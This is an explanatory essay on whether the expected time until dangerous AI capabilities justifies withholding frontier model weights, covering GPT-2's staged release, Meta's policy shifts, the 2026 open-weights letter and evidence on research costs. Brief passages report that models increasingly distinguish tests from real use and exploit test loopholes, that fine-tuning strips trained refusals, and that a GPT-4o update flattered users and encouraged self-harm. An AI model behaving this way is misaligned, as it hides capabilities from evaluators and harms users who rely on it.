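# Does the expected length of the AI development period justify keeping frontier models closed?

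## What does keeping a frontier model closed mean, and why does time matter?

Some AI developers let people use a model over the internet but keep the model itself on machines they control, as OpenAI does with most versions of ChatGPT. Others, such as the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the model for anyone to download. Whether to publish the most capable models is a long-running dispute in AI policy, and much of the dispute is about how long AI will take to become so capable that publishing a model would do serious harm. People who think that day is far off tend to say that keeping models closed wastes years of progress. People who think it is close, or that nobody can tell, answer that developers can't take back a model once they have published it.

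### Weights and access

A model's *weights* are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model without paying for its training.

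An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but that term properly covers more than the weights. Most developers of open-weight models do not release their training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models. A *closed model* is one whose weights stay with the developer. Outsiders' access to closed models varies. Some models are entirely internal, others are available through a chat application or a programming interface, and a few developers let customers retrain a model on the developer's own servers. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so which models count as frontier changes as newer ones arrive.

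Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why these controls don't carry over to published weights. A user who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo them, and people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with the refusals removed. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

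Users gain the control that the developer gives up. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which keeps medical or legal records on site. They can adapt it to a minority language that no large company serves. Researchers can study its internal workings, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

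Nobody can switch it off, either, and an episode in June 2026 showed why some users care about that. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on the afternoon of 12 June, that barred foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The episode may reassure people who worry about dangerous models, because a government was able to halt two models on the day it decided to. But a business that had built its products on them would probably see it as a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

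### Release runs in one direction

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer that keeps a model closed can publish it later. Meta, for example, declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model earlier in 2026, citing safety, and then pledged to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same problems, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

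Almost everyone in the debate accepts that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights signed by many companies, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point from the cautious side in a July 2026 company statement. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so the two sides also agree that harmless open models are worth having.

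The asymmetry is not complete. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not determined ones who find another copy. Attackers can also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. And the option to open a model later matters only if developers use it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* complains that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

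Waiting also causes a permanent loss. If a model that could safely have been public in 2026 stays closed until 2029, researchers lose three years of access that its later release cannot restore. But this loss builds up gradually, and the developer can stop it from growing at any time by releasing the model, whereas a mistaken release is complete at once. Economists call the value of postponing such a step until more is known *option value*.

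Permanence matters even for a model that is harmless on the day of release, although its weights do not become more capable on their own. The developer may be wrong about the model, as when outsiders found the fault in GPT-4o only after millions of people could use it. Users can also train new abilities into a model or connect it to better tools. These worries seem modest for a model far below any dangerous level, but they grow as models approach that level, which is why time matters.

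### What counts as dangerous, and compared with what

The *marginal risk* of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond existing models and other tools, which can be small even if the model is capable of harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, already scored about the same. Anyone looking for that kind of help could have downloaded one of those models before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, so on this test the marginal risk was small.

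In the same test, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score. A release can therefore have a low marginal risk while the total risk from all available models is high. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can add up. If, hypothetically, each of ten successive releases made some kind of attack 5% more likely than it was before, each would look tolerable, but after the tenth the attack would be about 63% more likely than before the first. A developer that always compares its model with its rivals' latest release will miss this cumulative increase. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm the model will do later.

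The *danger threshold* for a capability is the level above which publishing a model's weights would probably do more harm than good. Such capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons and conducting AI research. This level depends on the world as well as on the model, so two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold. For example, a model that can find software flaws does less damage once defenders have repaired most of them. The signatories of the open letter expect wide access to help defenders make those repairs. Amodei doubts that this works in biology, where he fears that an attacker could make a virus quickly while the defence against it takes years.

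The *development period* is the time from now until AI systems reach the capability at which open release would be seriously dangerous. Each capability has its own threshold, so there are several development periods, and much of the argument comes from people measuring different ones. Imagine two forecasters in 2026 who both expect dangerous cyber capability in 2027 and AI systems able to improve themselves without human help in 2034. The one who worries mostly about cyberattacks says a year is left, while the one who worries about self-improvement says eight. They seem to disagree about the speed of AI even though their forecasts are the same.

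In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, treats self-improving AI as the danger that matters. On that view, present open-weight models are not capable enough to start self-improvement, and their users lack the computing power for it. The urgent task is then to stop development inside the leading laboratories, whether or not they release their weights. Özcan and colleagues are concerned with a different end point, an AI system that gives someone of average expertise substantial help in creating a pathogen or mounting a cyberattack. A downloaded model might be enough for that, so danielms's argument does not answer their concern.

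The timeline is also ambiguous because developers reach the same capability at different times. Closed models have usually reached new capabilities first, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that open-weight models were less than a year behind on prominent tests. When the best closed model crosses a threshold, this is an immediate problem for its developer if it is considering publishing the model. A developer with weaker models is still some months from that threshold.

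### The two arguments

The question of timing had entered the debate by the time CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a guide to it following a US executive order on AI of October 2023. Some people who favour opening today's models, the guide noted, may oppose opening future ones. The case for openness, as far as it rests on time, goes like this:

1. The development period is long.
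2. Withholding weights slows research, competition and the spread of useful tools, and the loss accumulates for as long as the weights stay private.
3. Present models have a low marginal risk.
4. Therefore developers should release the weights of present frontier models.

The case for closure runs:

1. AI will soon cross a danger threshold, or nobody knows when it will.
2. The release of weights is permanent.
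3. Therefore developers should withhold the weights of frontier models.

Few people hold either argument in so bare a form. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* comes fairly close to the first, claiming that the greater risk "right now" is to innovation and liberty. On the other side, Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Yet they want release to depend on demonstrated safety, and Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so neither proposal would keep every frontier model private.

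Both arguments also lack a premise. If all three premises for openness are true, they justify releasing today's models, but they justify a standing policy of release only if whoever runs the policy can recognise the threshold ahead of time and will stop when it comes. A long development period makes both more likely by giving people more time to build tests and agree on rules, but it guarantees neither.

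The permanence of a release is a reason to withhold a model only if withholding it keeps the capability away from people who would misuse it. If a rival publishes an equally capable model six months later, closure has delayed access by six months, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Not knowing the date is also a weak argument for closure on its own. Nobody has ever known the date, so the same reasoning would have counted against every open-weight model released so far, including those that did no great harm. The argument needs some estimate of how likely a near date is.

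Once these gaps are filled in, the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- **The cost of withholding.** How much research and economic value is lost when a frontier model stays closed, given that people can still pay to use it? Özcan and colleagues found few studies of this for open-weight models in particular.
- **The date of danger.** When will models cross each threshold, and have they crossed any already?
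- **The delay gained.** How much later does a dangerous capability become freely available because one developer, or one country's developers, withheld it?
- **The chance of stopping in time.** Would developers who are used to publishing their weights notice the threshold and hold back the first model above it?

The last of these gets the least attention, probably because it looks like a detail that can be handled later, but it has become more worrying. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The developer of a closed model could still withdraw it after discovering the capability, but if the weights had been published, the discovery would come too late to act on.

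## Who has argued from how early or late it is?

The idea that a laboratory should publish less as AI gets closer dates from OpenAI's first weeks. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, set it out in an email of 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, had pointed Elon Musk, then one of OpenAI's backers, to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI system becomes enormously more capable soon after its creation. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Musk answered "Yup" to his conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

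Sutskever gave no date and no way of telling when AI had got close. He thought early openness was safe and helped OpenAI to hire, but he did not defend it by the progress it would bring. In the longer text that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes, he calls sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". He feared someone rich enough to build a system from published research, whereas people now worry more about someone who downloads a finished model.

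OpenAI (2024) released the email exchange in response to Musk's lawsuit, to show that he had never understood its mission as a promise to publish its most advanced systems.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI acted on the idea three years later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors include Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then his colleague, explains that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right, but it expected such concerns to grow as models improved. It also knew that other groups could build the same thing, so it aimed to keep the number of such groups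 small for a while and give researchers time to discuss the issue.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was thinking of much later systems when he told MIT Technology Review that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create those examples if none exist. OpenAI was using a weak model to practice for a strong one. The digital-rights group EFF warned at the time that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had adopted a similar release plan for its own model, applauded the gradual approach but wondered whether all the fanfare was warranted.

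OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November (Synced, 2019). In its August update, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a model of the full size. By November, other developers had released larger models. The last stage therefore added little risk, regardless of GPT-2's capabilities, and OpenAI completed it partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

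### Meta changes its mind twice

Meta was for years the large American company most committed to publishing its models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). These reasons don't depend on how early it is, but he added a condition that does. He said on a podcast the same year that it might not be safe to publish a model after a significant change in what AI could do.

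A year later he wrote as if that change were near. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo of 30 July 2025, he reported glimpses of Meta's systems improving themselves and said that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) was "now in sight". He thought the rest of the decade would probably be decisive, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This is a fairly pure version of the argument from time, since the company would publish less of the technology because it was getting close.

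Meta introduced its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta presented the closure as temporary and said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) favored a commercial explanation, that a company trying to catch up with its rivals doesn't want to give them its methods. The 2025 memo had given safety as the reason for being careful, but outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which motive was behind it.

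Then, on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. He now expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". If closeness were a reason for caution, he should have become more cautious, yet he announced that Meta would resume publishing some models. His argument was now about the balance of power. He wrote that one person with a superhuman ability to break into computers could get in almost anywhere, but if everybody had that ability, they would use it to repair their systems and all be safer. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them to itself. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

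An argument from the balance of power works equally well whether the danger is two or twenty years away. If anything, it gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, because whoever controls the best system then controls more. The essay's argument is therefore different from the argument that AI is still at an early stage, although it reaches a similar conclusion.

It also supports open weights less than it first seems to. Zuckerberg mostly promises free or cheap use of AI agents that Meta would run on its own computers, which would spread the use of superintelligence widely but leave Meta in control of it. Muse Glimmer, the model whose weights Meta published that day, has 30 billion parameters, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta praised it only in comparison with other models of its size. Meta promised to open a version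 of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. In practice, Meta was still deciding model by model what to open, much as the 2025 memo had said it would.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The dispute became a public fight in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American frontier models and officials in Washington considered restrictions. Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on 24 July with signatures from Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and about twenty other organisations. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

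The letter refers to timing only when the signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Calling a restriction premature implies that it would be right at some later time, but the signatories don't say when that would be or what capability would bring it about. Their other arguments would hold in 2036 as well as in 2026. They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models at low cost, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few closed providers would create a few points at which everything could fail at once.

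Amodei, by now the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks this fear applies whether or not that government publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse of published models. He proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models and wants them used to determine whether open ones are more dangerous.

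If a test finds that a model has no dangerous abilities, Amodei does not object to its release, whether that happens early or late. Three years earlier, his argument had depended more on timing. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, he said, according to NDTV, that the open models of the day posed relatively limited risks and that open-source work was good for most of science. But he worried about where open models were heading. Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, a hostile commentary, quotes him as saying that they were going down "a very dangerous path".

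The two statements are consistent with each other and with the GPT-2 announcement, which he helped write. Each time, he accepted that models without dangerous abilities were fine to publish and said the danger would come from more capable ones. Such a warning is hard to refute, because the speaker can always say that the danger still lies ahead. Tests are an improvement because a model can pass them, as long as someone decides beforehand what counts as passing.

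The day after his reply, Amodei signed a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Sutskever and Clark, who had written the GPT-2 announcement with him, also signed. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because competition and AI systems that do AI research were together speeding up progress. That is an argument from time, and a more urgent one than anything in Amodei's reply about open weights, but it concerns how fast laboratories build models, which could be too fast even if they published nothing.

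### Brooks and LeCun

Ben Brooks makes a more careful case for openness than the letter's signatories did in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He notes that OpenAI and Meta were both making a habit of opening models that were behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI, for instance, published its open model gpt-oss two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed one. Both companies justified the gap by citing uncertainty about what frontier models might do. Brooks thinks this reverses the burden of proof. He argues that society does not restrict electricity or the web based on speculation, so frontier models should be open by default, and governments should restrict them only on evidence that meets some minimum level of confidence. Otherwise, he warns, everyone will have to rent an essential technology from a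 handful of firms.

Brooks's principle is about evidence and dependence, and it doesn't depend on a date. But he supports it with the claim that, as of August 2025, even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim can go out of date even if the principle doesn't change. Brooks allows for this, since he would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. On this point he and Amodei are closer than their reputations suggest, and they differ mostly about what should happen when the evaluations are inconclusive.

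Zuckerberg and the signatories of the open letter also want to act on evidence of harm instead of a forecast. On biological risk, Zuckerberg would adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, and the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But a release is permanent, so a change of strategy after the harm could apply only to later models. This objection applies less to Brooks's version, because an evaluation can provide strong evidence before anyone has been hurt.

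Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, is the best-known person to argue that it is early. In 2023 he compared the language models of the time to a car that does three miles an hour and crashes often, according to Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. He said that a faster car is scarier but comes with brakes, seatbelts and airbags, and that AI will get its own safety features by letting many people work on it. He thinks AI has far to go because, as The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* explains, he does not believe language models lead to real intelligence. In his view, they reason badly, cannot plan and do not understand the physical world. He works instead on "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave.

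Even if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different method that nobody has yet made work, the development period for AI capable of cyberattacks may still be short, since a system can be very good at breaking into computers and very bad at planning a day in the physical world. His argument therefore also depends on language models being harmless for as long as they remain language models. He made a case for this at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* reports him as saying that today's AI spreads existing human knowledge and does not yet create any, so blocking it as too dangerous is medieval obscurantism.

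LeCun's premise looks weak for cyberattacks. The same article mentions that companies such as Mozilla found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview very impressive at computer security, and that the companies with access used it to find vulnerabilities. A previously unknown flaw is new knowledge in the sense that matters to an attacker. The premise holds up better for a model that only repeats what is in textbooks.

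By November 2026 LeCun was arguing about Amodei's motives. In a post on 22 November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers ever since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script, though NDTV points out that the history is more complicated than a simple ban. Nothing in the post depends on how early or late it is. Amodei had also disowned that goal in writing four months earlier, although someone who distrusts him will give that little weight.

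### Who gains from which answer

LeCun is right that Anthropic has something to gain. It sells access to closed models, and a free model that performs nearly as well takes customers away. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, made the same accusation in July. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition and said that this had never been his goal. Whatever else they achieved, his preferred measures would help Anthropic too. Tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest free models.

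The companies on the other side have just as much at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon, another signatory, rent out computing power, both of which people need to run free models. Meta depends on advertising, which according to PPC Land brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sells access to its models. The word "advertising" doesn't appear in his August 2026 essay. LeCun has spent years working on an alternative to the language models whose importance he disputes.

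Several parties in this dispute have also acted against their apparent interest. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed the letter for open weights, though they held back at first. Tech Trenches charges that Amodei always warns about products he doesn't sell, yet the same article lists Mythos, which Anthropic limited to vetted organisations in April 2026, saying it was too dangerous for general sale. A cynic can attribute this to self-interest too, since calling a product too powerful to sell is very good advertising. When each side can explain anything the other does by money, motives are no longer useful evidence, and it makes more sense to look at whether the warnings were right.

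### What the GPT-2 episode proves

GPT-2 is the oldest case, and those who think AI companies exaggerate have good reason to bring it up. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to deceive others on a large scale. When it published the full version nine months later, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as such models' output became more reliable. The report also covers a period when the public had only the smaller versions. Still, if OpenAI expected serious harm from models like GPT-2 in 2019, it was wrong.

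The tests that OpenAI's partners ran in those months largely confirmed that the model could do what OpenAI had feared. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, some of them selected by a person, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Yet as far as anyone could see, people hardly used the model for harm.

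This gives supporters of openness a better argument than the claim that the warnings were invented. Laboratory tests measure what a model makes possible, but harm also requires somebody who wants to cause it and finds the model more useful than what he already has. A propagandist in 2019 could write his own propaganda. Zuckerberg reasons similarly about chemistry, where people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. The argument is reassuring about spam, where a little misuse does little damage, but much less so about an engineered virus, where a single user could be enough to cause serious harm.

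The claim that GPT-2 shows later warnings to be false is too strong. A false alarm is evidence about how reliable the people who raised it are. Suppose you think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A forecaster then warns you about it, and you think he is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. A careful forecaster warns about every dangerous model and one in five harmless ones, while an alarmist warns about every model. If the forecaster has no track record, his warning should raise your estimate from 10% to about 16%. If he has already raised one false alarm, you should think he is five times as likely to be an alarmist as to be careful, and his warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%.

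The false alarm makes the warning much weaker evidence, but it doesn't bring the estimate below 10%. More false alarms from the same forecaster about models like GPT-2 wouldn't either, because the 10% has to come from evidence about the new model. A long series of harmless releases, each more capable than the last, would be a reason to lower it. GPT-2 adds very little to such a series. It sometimes described fires burning under water, so its harmlessness is almost no evidence about a model that finds unknown flaws in software.

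## What progress is lost when weights are withheld?

As far as anyone knows, GPT-2 did more for researchers than for propagandists. In 2021 a group at Stanford used its weights to develop prefix-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. In 2022 university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a way for models to handle long texts with less memory and computing power. Neither group could have done this work through a programming interface. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) counts more than 4,000 citations of the prefix-tuning paper and more than 2,000 of the paper on long texts.

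By then, though, GPT-2 was two or three years old and far behind the best closed models. The two papers show that having some model's weights helps research. The argument for openness depends on the stronger claim that research suffers when the weights of the best models stay private, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Work that needs the weights

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open-weight model families in the title or abstract. In 258 of them, researchers had used the model in a way that required its weights. Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, which are closed. In 129 of these, researchers had used the model, and in all 129 they had prompted it, meaning that they sent it inputs and studied its outputs. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers whose researchers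 had fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight.

| What researchers did with the weights | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned the model for a task or field | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | In a very limited form |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways | 16% | No |
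| Continued its general training | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. The limits on closed models are tight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, accepted at most 512 megabytes of examples, offered only a few settings, and did not let researchers see what changed inside the model.

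A paid interface is enough for a lot of other research. One team compared the programming ability of 26 models by prompting alone, and another used GPT-4 to produce more than a million pieces of feedback for training other models. Closed models are also easier for people without computing skills or hardware to use. But when a developer retires an old version, nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on it.

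Anyone with an account can test whether a closed model gives biased or harmful answers, but finding out why usually requires the weights. Researchers in Singapore identified the layers of two open models that mattered most for refusing harmful requests, and edited those layers to make the models harder to trick. Running a model on medical records without sending them off site also requires the weights, and the developers of SkinGPT-4, a system for diagnosing skin diseases, built it around an open language model.

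None of this measures how much research would disappear if weights were private. Miller and colleagues selected the 258 papers because the research in them needed weights, so the percentages describe only that group. Some of the researchers might have done something equally useful with a closed model. Most of the models in the study were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and could run on one graphics processor or a few. Many university groups could not run a frontier model even if they had its weights, and a good small model is often all they need. For example, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

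Research on behaviour that only the most capable models show probably suffers most when frontier weights are withheld. Some recent models, for example, can tell a test from real use. To learn how a model does this, researchers need to study the internals of one that does it, so a small model from 2023 won't help.

### Withholding weights and withholding methods

A laboratory can publish how it built a model but withhold the weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 for most of 2019, and several groups replicated the model before its full version was public. A laboratory can also release the weights without fully disclosing how it built the model. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues studied came with its training data, so outsiders with the weights still could not trace how particular data had shaped a model's behaviour.

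For progress in AI itself, methods may matter more than weights. Prefix-tuning spread because people read about it and applied it to other models, and they didn't need the copy of GPT-2 its inventors had used. If a lab kept its weights private but published every such technique, outsiders would lose less than the debate about weights suggests.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that outsiders could once learn a lot through distillation, but that the most important ingredients for coding agents are now the simulated environments where a model practises and the prompts that place it there. Developers can hide these much more easily. If that is right, people who run a published model will still find it as useful, but they will learn less from it about how to build the next one.

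Releasing weights gives a finished capability to people who could never have trained a model, while publishing methods helps only those with the money to train one, the group Sutskever worried about in 2016. A laboratory that fears misuse by individuals could therefore withhold its weights, publish its methods, and avoid much of the harm to research. Leading laboratories mostly withhold both, which is hard to explain by that fear alone.

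### What open models save their users

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. Open models cost about 84% less to use than closed ones, because any company can host them and hosts must compete on price. Open models scored only slightly lower on tests and usually caught up within months. Yet closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens customers used (tokens are the word fragments used to measure usage) and more than 95% of the revenue.

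Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had chosen a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Their preferred estimate is that users across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if all such customers had switched. Their other estimates range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The open models in this calculation already existed and customers chose not to use them, so the result does not measure what is lost by keeping models closed. Nagle and Yue cannot tell whether the customers were wasting money or paying for something the tests do not measure, such as a supplier they trusted.

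A second calculation comes closer to estimating the losses from closure. Nagle and Yue found that existing users of open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion if they switched to closed ones. The upper figure is about 3.5% of their lowest estimate of the market, $35.1 billion. The calculation leaves out fine-tuned models, models that people run on their own machines, and research that builds on open models, and Nagle and Yue think the omitted benefits could be larger than the savings they measured. Closed firms might also raise their prices if they had no free rivals.

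The figure may also be out of date. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter at 69.1% in a more recent snapshot. If his count is comparable, customers now get a good part of the savings they were missing, and would lose much more if developers stopped releasing new open models.

### What bond prices can and can't tell

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, uses US government bond yields to gauge what investors expect from open and closed AI. In theory, people have less reason to save if they expect either to be much richer soon or to face a catastrophe, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. He measured how yields moved, compared with their usual trend, from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) from late 2022 to 2025.

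Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect was close to zero. The difference between open and closed models was clearer than any difference by performance or distance from the frontier. Attributing these movements to the releases requires assuming that companies do not time releases to coincide with other news that affects bonds.

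Even if that assumption holds, the result doesn't help either side much. A rise in yields after open releases could mean that investors expect open models to speed up growth or to make a disaster more likely. It could also mean that more firms borrow to build on an open model. The movements in inflation-protected bonds were only a little over half as large, so part of the effect seems to come from expected inflation. Björkegren says that many explanations fit. His study is some evidence that investors think openness matters, but it doesn't show whether they think it is good.

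### Genes and mice

Biology offers better evidence on how restricted access affects research. By 2001 the private firm Celera had sequenced many human genes that its public competitor, the Human Genome Project, had not yet reached. Celera let academics use its data for free in non-commercial research, but companies paid millions of dollars a year for access and had to negotiate a licence for any product. The restriction covered 1,682 genes for up to two years, and everyone knew it would end once the public project sequenced the same genes, by 2003.

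In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared the Celera genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first and left less promising ones to Celera.

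So Williams made two further comparisons. She followed the same genes before and after the restriction ended, which controls for any lasting differences between genes. She also compared Celera's genes among themselves, since the public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The amount scientists had published about a gene in earlier decades did not predict the year it was freed, so the delay was close to random. From all the tests together, she concludes that the restriction reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

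Her last comparison also shows that, after access returned, scientists were soon publishing about as much each year on the genes freed in 2003 as on those freed in 2002. But they knew less about what the later group did, and the gap was still there at the end of the decade. The data are consistent with a simple explanation, that each extra year of restriction means a year of lost research that nobody makes up later.

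In the second case, DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 opened the techniques to academics. Before that, researchers needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. Afterwards they filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

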